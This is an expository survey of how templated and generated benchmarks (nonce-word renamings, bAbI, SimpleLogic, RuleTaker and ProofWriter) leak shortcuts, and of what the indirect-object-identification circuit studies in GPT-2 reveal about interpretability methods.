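McPheat and colleagues conclude that the model cannot systematically understand and compose the new words. But GPT-4o failed on most one-step stories, which require combining at most two words for a diagonal. The invented words roughly halved o4-mini's score at every story length, so each extra step reduced its score by about the same proportion in either language. Its difficulty also seems to lie in learning the vocabulary, not in combining the statements afterwards.

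The lesson also has mistakes in three of its 25 sentence pairs, where the invented version doesn't match the English. One uses "voure", which means "right" everywhere else, for an object that the English puts at six o'clock, directly below. Another uses the words for "lower left" where the English has "over". Because of that error, solving the fourth example in the invented language gives "lower-left", but the prompt's answer is "left". A careful solver might well conclude that the words have no fixed meaning.

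Adding a glossary would show how much of the loss comes from learning the vocabulary. Vocabulary might not explain all of it, because o4-mini scored only 30 per cent on one-step stories in Swedish, even though it can surely translate the Swedish words for left and right. GPT-4o scored 82 per cent on the same task. Something else in the set-up, such as the required answer format, may have lowered o4-mini's score.

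The same benchmark has versions that use nonce words for the objects' names instead of for the directions. Both models scored about the same whether the objects had letter codes, people's names, city names or nonce names. Nonce words therefore don't lower scores by themselves. A solver only needs to recognise an object's name when it appears again, whereas it has to know what a direction word means.

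Decoding takes work even with a complete key. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 fixed text-altering rules to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average, and up to 100 per cent under some of the rules. Golikov and colleagues list several kinds of failure, including a breakdown in how the models process the altered tokens. A model that is good at mathematics can therefore fail a problem because it can't read it.

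Decoding may also interfere with the reasoning that follows. When the researchers asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one session, accuracy fell on the later problems, and the researchers suggest that earlier reasoning steps disrupt later ones. If so, a long decoding stage could make the mathematics harder even when the model decodes everything correctly. Having the model decode the problem in one session and solve the decoded text in a new one would test this.

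### Choosing and reporting several namings

Renaming is also a common check in mathematics, often alongside others. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition based on olympiad problems, includes rewrites that rename variables or entities without changing the problem's structure. Other rewrites rephrase the problem or use expert knowledge to make it trickier. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B fell from 70 to 20 per cent after an expert edit, so that drop is not evidence about the effect of renaming.

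*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tries to predict which correct answers will survive such changes. It takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and compares the model's accuracy across seven kinds of rewrite, including renaming. The model's success counts as "robust" if the largest drop in accuracy is at most 10 points, and as "spurious" if it is at least 25 points. Because the label depends on the largest drop, a success can count as "spurious" even when renaming doesn't lower the model's accuracy.

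Taking the largest of several drops also exaggerates the effect of chance. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on every kind of rewrite, and a tester tries each kind ten times. The probability of three or more failures on a given kind is 7 per cent. With seven kinds, the probability of three or more failures on at least one of them is 1 − 0.93⁷, or about 40 per cent. The model would often receive the label "spurious" even though no kind of rewrite affected it more than any other. Trying many namings and reporting only the worst result exaggerates chance in the same way.

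A tester who uses a single naming can't tell whether it is typical. Excluding the random strings, the 14 main namings in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* gave an average score of 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The average of five namings drawn at random from such a collection would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. Reporting that average along with the highest and lowest scores gives readers a much better idea of how much the result depends on the names.

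## Regularities that a text generator adds: bAbI and synthetic logic

Renaming can remove only shortcuts that depend on particular words. When a program generates the questions, it also creates patterns in the choice of questions, the length of the stories and the number of rules per problem, and renaming doesn't change these.

### How bAbI makes a story

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, introduced bAbI, a collection of 20 simple question-answering tasks. Each is meant to test one skill, such as combining two facts, counting or following a pronoun. A program generates the stories like this:

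1. It sets up a small world of people, places and objects, much like an old text adventure game.
2. It picks events at random from those that the world allows. Nobody can take an object that someone else is holding, for instance, and *bAbI tasks*, the documentation of the program, adds that John can't move to the kitchen if he is already there.
3. It writes a sentence for each event and varies the wording a little, so that "get" may become "picked up", "grabbed" or "took".
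4. It asks a question about the world and looks up the answer in the simulation. It also records the *supporting facts*, the sentences from which the answer follows.

This story from the second task appears in the tutorial *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks*. The commands in the middle column are reconstructions in the program's style.

| Line | Event | Sentence |
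|---|---|---|
| 1 | john go bedroom | John moved to the bedroom. |
| 2 | mary get football | Mary grabbed the football there. |
| 3 | sandra go bedroom | Sandra journeyed to the bedroom. |
| 4 | sandra go hallway | Sandra went back to the hallway. |
| 5 | mary go garden | Mary moved to the garden. |
| 6 | mary go office | Mary journeyed to the office. |

The question is where the football is. The answer is the office, and the supporting facts are lines 2 and 6.

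*Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* (2016) counts just 19 distinct words in the first task, which asks only where people are. Four people, six places and five ways of saying that someone moved give 120 possible statements.

Weston and colleagues described the bAbI tasks as prerequisites for understanding language. If a system fails one, it will probably fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, but a system that passes them all is not necessarily close to full reasoning. They hoped that success or failure on a task would show unequivocally what a system can do. They set the pass mark at 95 per cent, which they admitted was arbitrary. In 2015, a simple classifier based on short word sequences averaged 34 per cent and a standard neural network averaged 49. Their own best network averaged 93, but it was also shown during training which facts supported each answer.

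### The release with shuffled letters

Weston and colleagues also released the tasks in Hindi and in a version that people can't read. The letters in this version are shuffled, according to *BabiQa*, the documentation of a public copy of the data, although the paper's phrase "shuffled English words" could suggest a change of word order. Most of the version's test files are exactly the same size as the English ones (306,631 bytes for the second task, for example), which is consistent with changing the letters but keeping every word the same length.

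The unreadable words were meant to stop developers from using existing tools for analysing English. A system has to rely on the training data instead, like a learner who meets a language for the first time. Weston and colleagues expected a good learning method to do about equally well in all three versions.

The shuffled release of bAbI is an early symbolic version, and it works well for testing whether a system depends on outside knowledge of English. But if each word always becomes the same string, a network with no prior knowledge of English can exploit the same patterns in the shuffled stories as in the originals. Equal scores on the two versions therefore show that a system doesn't depend on outside knowledge of English, but it may still be using those patterns instead of following the story.

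### Answering without the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, looked for such patterns with partial-input baselines. To make a passage-only version of bAbI, they kept each story with its answer but attached a random question. To make a question-only version, they kept the question and randomised the story. They then trained a memory network on each version. These are some of the results, in per cent:

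| Task | Story and question | Question only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One supporting fact | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2. Two supporting facts | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 7. Counting | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| 9. Negation (yes or no) | 99 | 64 | 63 |
| 18. Sizes (yes or no) | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| 20. Motives | 100 | 70 | 100 |

Kaushik and Lipton report that a network given only the story reached more than 50 per cent accuracy on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks. That is less impressive on tasks 9 and 18, where a guess is right about half the time, but guessing one of the six places in task 1 would give only 17 per cent. On task 3, the network did better with a random question than with the right one.

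They don't explain how the answers leak, but the football story suggests one way. The football is the only object that anyone touches, and the program generates only questions that the story answers, so it can't generate one about the milk. A network can therefore infer the question from the story and work out where the football is. It may still have to connect the football with Mary and Mary with the office, so a high story-only score doesn't prove that it skipped the reasoning. But in this story it could also name the last place mentioned and be right.

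For the first task, a rough calculation shows how large such a leak can be. Suppose each sentence moves a random person to a random place, and after every two sentences the program asks about someone it has already mentioned. A solver can ignore the question and answer with the most common location among these people. This works fairly well because there are often only two people to consider, or two of them are in the same room. The solver would be right 69 per cent of the time on the first question of a story and 46 per cent on the fifth, and its average over five questions would be 53 per cent, the same as the network's score. The exact match may be luck, but the network need not have found anything more subtle to reach that score.

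Random strings would not change this calculation, because it depends only on the number of people and places.

Task 18, which asks whether one object fits inside another, probably has a different leak. If the objects have the same relative sizes in every story, a network can learn from training that the chocolates always fit in the suitcase. The shuffled release keeps this shortcut. Removing it would require giving the objects new names in every story, much as Hermann and colleagues reshuffle their markers.

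### Recombining the tasks

By 2021, the best models averaged over 99 per cent on the original bAbI tasks. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) asked what this showed about the models' ability to follow stories. A separate script generates each task, so some features never occur in the same story. Task 2 has people carrying objects but no pronouns, while task 11 has pronouns but no objects. A model can get full marks on both without ever seeing a story like "Mary picked up the football. Then she went to the garden."

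Tamari and colleagues wrote a more flexible generator and used it to mix the events, pronouns and questions of several tasks. They trained models on the original tasks and tested them on the mixtures. The table gives results, in per cent, for STM, a network designed for problems like bAbI, and for Google's pretrained T5.

| Tasks mixed | STM, original tests | STM, mixed test | T5, original tests | T5, mixed test |
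|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 | 67.6 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 7 | 99.4 | 26.7 | 99.8 | 62.7 |
| 12 | 99.3 | 35.7 | 99.5 | 67.4 |

The original tests could not tell the two models apart, but the mixed ones show that T5 had learned something much more general.

Part of the drop comes from the mixed questions being longer problems, not just new combinations. With 12 tasks, they require 3.7 supporting facts on average, compared with about 1.6 in the original tasks. In a later experiment, Tamari and colleagues added questions to the original training stories. T5 then correctly answered 92 per cent of the mixed questions that need one supporting fact, but only 68 per cent of those that need three or more.

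Some errors can be traced to questions missing from the original scripts. When one person gives another an object, both must be in the same place. Only two of the 12 tasks include giving, and neither has questions about where people are, so a model can answer them without learning this rule. Adding questions about the locations of people and objects more than tripled the training data but raised T5's score only from 67.4 to 72.2 per cent. A new, more varied set of fewer than 25,000 questions raised it to 84.8 per cent. Even then, T5 often answered "Where is Mary?" correctly but got the equivalent yes-or-no question wrong.

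Tamari and colleagues also checked whether the tests rank models in the same order as SQuAD, the set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The correlation was between −0.40 and 0.08 for the original tasks and 0.92 for the mixture of seven tasks. A high score on the original bAbI is therefore weak evidence that a model reads real text well, partly because so many models have nearly the same score.

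### bAbI stories inside long books

Current work mostly uses bAbI to test how well models handle long texts. BABILong, which Kuratov and colleagues introduced in 2024, scatters the sentences of a bAbI story through long passages from books, so a model has to find those sentences before it can combine them. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026), like many evaluations, uses the first five tasks.

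*Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that MegaBeam, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 73 per cent with one supporting fact in texts of 64,000 tokens and 29 per cent in texts of 512,000. With two supporting facts, its score fell from 33 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 3 per cent at 512,000. With three, it scored only 35 to 41 per cent even in the shorter texts, so length can't be the only reason for its failures there.

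According to *Q-RAG* (2025), most systems do worst on the task with three supporting facts, which asks questions like where the football was before the garden. The paper's system learns to retrieve the relevant sentences, and its performance on this task drops almost not at all in texts of up to 10 million tokens. But it and several of its competitors were trained on BABILong, so they could also have learned regularities in the generated text. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) notes that even the leading language models still have room to improve on this task.

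These results are about finding and ordering facts in a long text. The fixed sentence patterns may make the facts easier to find, since a sentence like "Mary journeyed to the office" probably stands out in an old novel. *Voltic* (2026) also points out that the released sets don't contain exactly the same questions at every length, so some of the difference in results between two lengths may come from the questions.

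### Logic problems whose words carry no information

In bAbI, words like "grabbed" still have their usual meaning. A generator can also produce problems whose words tell the solver nothing at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, created such problems in a collection called SimpleLogic. Each problem has facts, rules and a query:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tall.
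- Rules: Kind and tall, brave. Brave, quiet. Rude, tall.
- Query: Alice is quiet.

"Kind and tall, brave" means that if Alice is kind and tall, she is brave. The solver must say whether the query follows from the facts and rules. Suppose the query is that Alice is quiet. Alice is kind and tall, so she is brave, and because she is brave, she is quiet. The answer is "true", and the proof has a depth of two. If the query were that Alice is rude, the answer would be "false", because the facts and rules don't imply it.

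The adjectives are drawn at random from a list of 150, so a problem can describe kind people as cruel. They serve only as labels, like "wumpus" in PrOntoQA. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and proofs have a depth of up to six.

Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. With *rule-priority sampling*, the program picks facts and rules at random and then computes the answer. With *label-priority sampling*, it first randomly assigns which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules that agree with this assignment. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but some more often than others.

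They trained BERT on hundreds of thousands of problems from one method and tested it on problems from both. The table shows its accuracy as a percentage.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
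| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training BERT on both kinds of data didn't solve the problem. The model did well on both, but its accuracy at depth six fell to 55.2 per cent when the researchers changed the label-priority method slightly so that more queries had several possible proofs.

BERT is large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights with which it solves every problem in the collection, but training didn't produce these weights. With them, the first layer reads the problem, and each later layer applies the rules once and adds the conclusions to the known facts.

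They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, since the rules of logic are the same however the problems are sampled. The evidence for this is strong for long proofs. But after rule-priority training, BERT solved 99.3 per cent of the label-priority problems at depth two, which would be hard to do with crude statistics. It may have learned a method that works for short proofs and guessed at longer ones from patterns in the training data.

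### Counting the rules instead of reading them

One of these patterns is the number of rules. In a problem with only three adjectives (kind, tall and brave), the single fact might be that Alice is kind, and the query whether she is brave. If each rule has one condition, six rules are possible: kind to tall, kind to brave, tall to kind, tall to brave, brave to kind, and brave to tall. The query follows if the problem contains the rule from kind to brave, or both the rule from kind to tall and the one from tall to brave.

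| Number of rules | Possible sets of rules | Sets that prove "brave" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Suppose a program picks a number from zero to six and then a random set of that many rules. A solver that answers "true" whenever there are at least three rules will be right 85 per cent of the time, without using what the rules state.

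The same happens on a larger scale in SimpleLogic. In the rule-priority data, 49.9 per cent of queries are provable in problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7 per cent in problems with 80 rules.

Replacing "kind", "tall" and "brave" with random strings would leave every number in the table the same, so removing lexical shortcuts doesn't remove structural ones. Comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal the structural shortcuts either. A solver that counts rules gets the same score with either set of names, and its natural-symbolic gap of zero could easily be mistaken for evidence of abstract reasoning.

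### Why nobody can balance every pattern away

The link between the number of rules and the answer follows from logic itself, unlike the patterns that crowd workers' habits left in SNLI. Adding a rule can make a new conclusion provable, but it can't invalidate an existing proof. With more rules, a query is therefore more likely to be provable under almost any way of generating problems, unless someone deliberately prevents it. Zhang and colleagues found the pattern with both of their generation methods and also when every possible problem was equally likely. Its exact shape differed, however, so a network that relies on it in one dataset will misjudge problems in another.

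Other patterns have similar causes. A query is more likely to be provable when there are more facts, and less likely when each rule has more conditions, because a rule only applies if all its conditions hold.

A tester can remove one pattern by balancing the data. Suppose that a share *p* of the problems with a certain number of rules is provable, and that *p* is more than half. The tester keeps all the unprovable problems and an equal number of provable ones, which leaves a share of 2(1 − *p*). To end up with as many problems as before, the program must generate

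1 / (2(1 − *p*))

times as many. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only 339 would remain, so the program would need to generate nearly seven times as many.

Zhang and colleagues did this for problems with up to 80 rules, which required generating 5.6 million problems. BERT trained on the unbalanced data scored 95.5 per cent on unbalanced problems of depth six but 88.3 per cent on balanced ones, so it had made some use of the number of rules. Training on balanced data raised its score on label-priority problems of that depth from 57.3 to 68.1 per cent, still far below the 99 per cent scored by the network trained on label-priority problems.

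Balancing several patterns at once quickly becomes expensive, because together they predict the answer better than any one of them does:

| Problems with | Provable | Problems to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 56 times as many |

(The rule length here includes the conclusion and counts each fact as a rule of length one.)

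Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could balance every feature of the problems, because the complete list of facts and rules is itself a feature, and it determines the answer. Somewhere between counting the rules and working through them all, a solver stops using a shortcut and starts reasoning. For example, if "Alice is rude" is not among the facts and no rule ends in "rude", then nobody can prove that Alice is rude. A solver that checks only this is using a simple pattern, but its inference is valid.

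A tester can still decide which patterns would make a score misleading and check for those. The tester can train a simple classifier on only the counts of facts and rules, as a partial-input baseline. The tester can also use test problems from a different generator, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

SimpleLogic was partly a response to earlier, more optimistic results. In 2020, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson's RuleTaker project trained networks to answer questions about facts and rules written in simple English. ProofWriter, by Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark, followed in 2021 and also generated the proofs. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, credit these projects with first showing that transformers can act as approximate theorem provers, even for proofs deeper than those in training.

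Proofs deeper than those in training are a harder test than new problems of the same depth. But a network can pass this test and still depend on how the program picks facts and rules, if the program picks them the same way in training and testing. Zhang and colleagues kept the range of depths fixed and changed how the program picks facts and rules, which exposed a weakness that a test of depth alone could miss.

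### Editing problems to reverse the answer

Vompa and Tammet tried to weaken the patterns without discarding most of the data. For each problem in their training data, they made a near copy with the opposite answer. For example, if Alice is kind, kind people are tall, and tall people are brave, then the query "Alice is brave" is provable. Changing the last rule to "quiet people are brave" makes the query unprovable, provided nothing shows that Alice is quiet. The edited problem has the same number of facts, rules, and rules that end in "brave", so counting them doesn't help predict the answer.

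To make an unprovable query provable, their program adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. To make a provable query unprovable, it removes rules or facts until no proof is left, usually adding a harmless replacement each time. This often takes several steps because a query may have more than one proof.

The next table shows the correlation between some features and the right answer, where 0 means no linear relationship.

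| Feature | Original problems | Edited copies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules (label-priority) | 0.42 | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| Number of rules (rule-priority) | 0.28 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| Rules that end in the query (rule-priority) | 0.49 | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| Ratio of rules to facts (rule-priority) | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.10 |

The correlations are mostly reversed in the edited copies, because each copy has similar counts to its original but the opposite answer. In the combined data, the number of rules is almost useless for predicting the answer, but the last two features still help somewhat. Vompa and Tammet also warn that a network might learn to tell original problems from edited ones and then apply the old patterns only to the originals. The low overall correlations would not rule this out.

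They found another shortcut in how researchers had balanced the problems' difficulty. For a provable query, depth is the number of rounds of applying the rules before the query appears. An unprovable query never appears, so Zhang and colleagues measured its depth by searching backwards from it. In many of these problems, applying the rules forwards produces nothing new after only a few rounds. A network could therefore predict that a query is provable from a long chain of conclusions, whether or not the chain leads to the query. Vompa and Tammet instead matched provable and unprovable problems by the number of forward rounds.

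To measure the effect of the edited copies, Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers on rule-priority problems and tested them on label-priority ones. When the networks also learned from written proofs, the copies raised the accuracy of their direct answers by about 7 points (±3). When the networks learned from the answers alone, the copies made no clear difference on problems of the size and depth used in training. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that has learned only shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once the shortcuts are removed. Learning from written proofs had a larger effect than the copies did, about 19 points.

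Their networks also receive labels that mark each symbol as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query, so they don't have to parse sentences. The task is therefore even further from ordinary reading than SimpleLogic's fixed templates are.

Vompa and Tammet also gave problems of both kinds to open language models with about 30 billion parameters, using numbers in place of adjectives. These models had no special training on the problems and saw only one worked example. When they had to answer without written reasoning, their accuracy on label-priority problems fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, from depth two onwards. With written reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B stayed above 90 per cent on both kinds of problem. BERT therefore struggled with a second sampling method because it had trained on one generator's problems and learned to answer them without a step-by-step proof,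 not because of a general limit of language models.

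## Indirect object identification: what a templated prompt reveals about a model's workings

BERT's scores on SimpleLogic did not show which rule the network was following. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to answer such questions by studying how the parts of a network produce its behaviour, as the work on QwQ-32B's activations did for planning. They rely heavily on templates, because an experiment on one part of a network needs pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect.

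### Two names and a gift

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced a test sentence that is now widely used in interpretability research. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict the next word, "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is its indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Researchers call the task *indirect object identification*, or IOI.

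A program fills 15 sentence frames with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a list of common words. Each frame comes in two orders. If A is the recipient and B the giver, the sentence above has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary). Starting it with "When John and Mary" instead gives BABA. Both orders matter because the answer to an ABBA prompt is always the first name.

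The usual score is the *logit difference*. A logit is the number a model computes for each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the same measure as the margin in Gao and Gao's experiments with labels. OpenAI's GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and it preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of them. But the score compares only the two names, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent among all possible next tokens.

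### Why the words have to line up

All the names, places and objects are one token long, so each word of a frame always has the same position. This makes it possible to swap parts of the model's computation between two sentences:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and note the logit difference.
2. Run it on the same frame with three unrelated names, so that Mary and John go to the store and Paul gives a drink to someone. No name is repeated, and nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John.
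3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the output of one attention head (one of the attention units described earlier) with its output from step 2.
4. If the logit difference falls, the head was carrying information that the model needed.

Wang and colleagues' version, *path patching*, replaces only what one head sends to a chosen later part of the network, which shows whether that part depends on the head. If one sentence contained "John" and the other a three-token name, the later words would no longer line up, and the experiment would insert information about the wrong word.

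The researchers knocked out many attention heads at once by replacing each head's output with its average over three-name sentences built from the same template. The average output at a name's position still indicates that the word is a name, but not which name it is or whether it has occurred before. This method wouldn't work on ordinary prose, where sentences rarely have the same kind of word at every position.

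### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts that produces some behaviour. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads.

| Heads | Number | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
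| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one, which also gives its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end, attend to the second "John" and steer the name-mover heads away from John |
| Name-mover | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Take over if the name-mover heads are knocked out |

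The name-mover heads copy names. When the researchers passed a name through the weights of one of these heads, it came out among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

When the researchers knocked out everything outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. The circuit therefore kept 87 per cent of the model's performance, a measure they call *faithfulness*. Faithfulness alone is weak evidence that a circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model. When the researchers removed certain sets of heads from both the model and the full circuit, the two scores differed by up to 3.09, so the model can do the task in ways that the circuit doesn't include.

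One of their experiments shows how much the circuit depends on particular names. The S-inhibition heads could steer the name-mover heads away from the word "John" or away from the place where "John" first stood. To separate these, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output for other sentences:

| Source of the S-inhibition heads' output | Logit difference |
|---|---|
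| The original sentence | 3.55 |
| Same order, random names | 2.45 |
| Original names, first two swapped | −0.99 |
| Mary as the giver, in the original frame | −3.16 |

When the names are replaced with random ones, only the position information is still correct, but more than two thirds of the logit difference remains. The logit difference is roughly 2.31P + 0.99N, where P is 1 when the position is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and N is 1, 0 or −1 when the name is correct, unrelated or reversed. At this stage the model mostly uses information about position in the sentence, which would work equally well for any names, but the names themselves contribute about a third of the difference.

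This circuit is now mainly of historical interest as an account of language models. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters, and the researchers found signs of more complex behaviour even in the next larger GPT-2. But developers of interpretability methods still use the circuit as a standard test case. This raises the problem of recognition again for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that seems to discover the circuit's heads may be remembering them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a language model that, when asked what it knew about the IOI circuit, correctly listed all three name-mover heads and all four S-inhibition heads by number.

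### A rule that needs no grammar

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. This rule produces the right answer to every prompt in the set, and it does not involve giving. In two of the 15 frames, nobody gives anything; the two people argue, and then one says something to the other.

A test made from these frames therefore can't show that a model understands who receives a gift. Replacing the names with symbols wouldn't help, because the rule, like the lexical overlap heuristic that McCoy and colleagues studied, depends on repetition.

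The heads don't seem to be specialised for sentences about giving, either. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that most of the circuit's components also work on a task where the model has to name the colour of an object mentioned earlier. They seem to find and copy the right earlier word.

### Repeating the other name

If the model follows the simple rule, it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her the milk. GPT-2 small then wrongly preferred John 23 per cent of the time, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the model preferred John only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the added text alone did not cause the errors.

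Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit as well as the model. One version of their prompts mentions John and Mary twice each, and another mentions Mary a third time. In both cases the simple rule removes both names, leaving no answer. For the version with three mentions of Mary, they expected the circuit to suppress her name most strongly and answer "John".

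| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

When Mary was mentioned twice, the model got worse but still preferred her about 89 per cent of the time. The circuit, which is supposed to explain the model, did much better than the model. Its faithfulness was 259 per cent when she was mentioned three times.

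Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit. In the original prompts only John's name is repeated, so the search kept just one route into the duplicate-token heads, the one from the second "John". The test replaces activations outside the circuit with averages, which leaves the circuit unable to detect when Mary's name is repeated too, and it always suppresses John. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject, and stress that the full model doesn't work this way. The circuit's high scores therefore come from the template and the replacement of outside activations with averages.

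They then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found that the same 26 heads were enough, with 10 more connections for each extra mention of Mary. The new circuits kept 77 and 79 per cent of the model's performance. So the model uses the same parts to detect when either name is repeated, and the two detections compete. One previous-token head attends most to whichever name came first, which may be why the model does better when Mary is mentioned before John.

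The model's success on these prompts rules out the strict version of the simple rule, but it is not evidence that the model uses grammar. John is the last name before the blank in all of them, so "choose the name that was not mentioned last" gives the right answer whether Mary occurs once, twice or three times. A better test would be "When Mary and John went to the store, John, whom Mary had invited, gave a drink to". Both names occur twice and Mary comes last, so neither shortcut gives the right answer.

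### Different circuits for different word orders

A circuit found by averaging over many prompts may combine several different procedures. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt. For each attention head that matters, they look for the *signals* that make it attend where it does. These are the small parts of earlier components' outputs without which the head's attention would drop below a threshold. They then repeat the search for the components that produced the signals.

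They traced the circuits for IOI prompts that the models had answered correctly, balanced across the two name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings, and measured how much the circuits for each pair of prompts overlapped. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed smaller groups based on wording.

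The most important name-mover head in GPT-2 works in both orders but receives very different signals in each. In BABA prompts, where the recipient is the second name, several heads mark her as the "second item in a parallel pair", and the name-mover head detects that mark. In ABBA prompts it relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63 per cent of those for GPT-2 passed a statistical check against random text. But *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had used another method and found something similar in its BABA example, where the name-mover heads find the recipient by a feature for consecutive entities.

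The order of the names doesn't change the task for a human reader, so this result is about the template and how particular models respond to it. Franco and colleagues found the same pattern across languages in a multilingual model, where IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by the order of the names and only then by language.

The result also shows the risk of testing with a single wording. Someone who tested GPT-2 only on BABA prompts could conclude that it solves the task by marking the second of two paired names, but that description is true of only half the original prompts.

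### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, question whether a behaviour has just one circuit. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could do the IOI task alone, with all other connections set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500, and both always scored the right name above the wrong one. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections in the two sets combined.

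The real overlap is about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share. It is still small, and the researchers call it close to what chance would produce. Over 20 searches with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in every set. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly have none in common, and these 11 alone were enough for over 90 per cent accuracy, though Chen and colleagues consider the overlap negligible.

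They even reduced the set to three connections, which still gave the right name the higher logit 86.7 per cent of the time. These run from the input to the model's first non-attention layer, from that layer to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name-mover, which lowers the logit of names it attends to. With the head's other inputs set to zero, nothing directs its attention to particular words, so it should attend equally to all of them. It would then lower the logit of "John" twice as much as that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice.

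If this explanation is right, the three connections only count names. They should fail when Mary's name also occurs twice, and rank "John" above "Mary" when Mary's name occurs three times. They would also push "Mary" below names that aren't in the sentence, but the score wouldn't show this because it compares only Mary with John.

Chen and colleagues also argue that no part of this core is indispensable. When they excluded all three connections, they could no longer find a circuit with over 80 per cent accuracy on the mixed prompts, but they did find good circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. This comparison isn't fair, because separating the orders restores a positional shortcut that mixing them had removed. The answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and the second in BABA prompts, so these circuits don't need to detect any repetition.

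The differences between the circuits also depend on what the search has to preserve. With another method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their connections when the search only had to get the right name, and 34 per cent when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all words. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to remove connections while staying close to the model's full output, and reports that the resulting circuits contained the published components. The program chose from 3,000 preselected connections, which would also make the results more alike. Many of the alternative circuits may therefore exist because choosing between two names is an easy requirement to meet.

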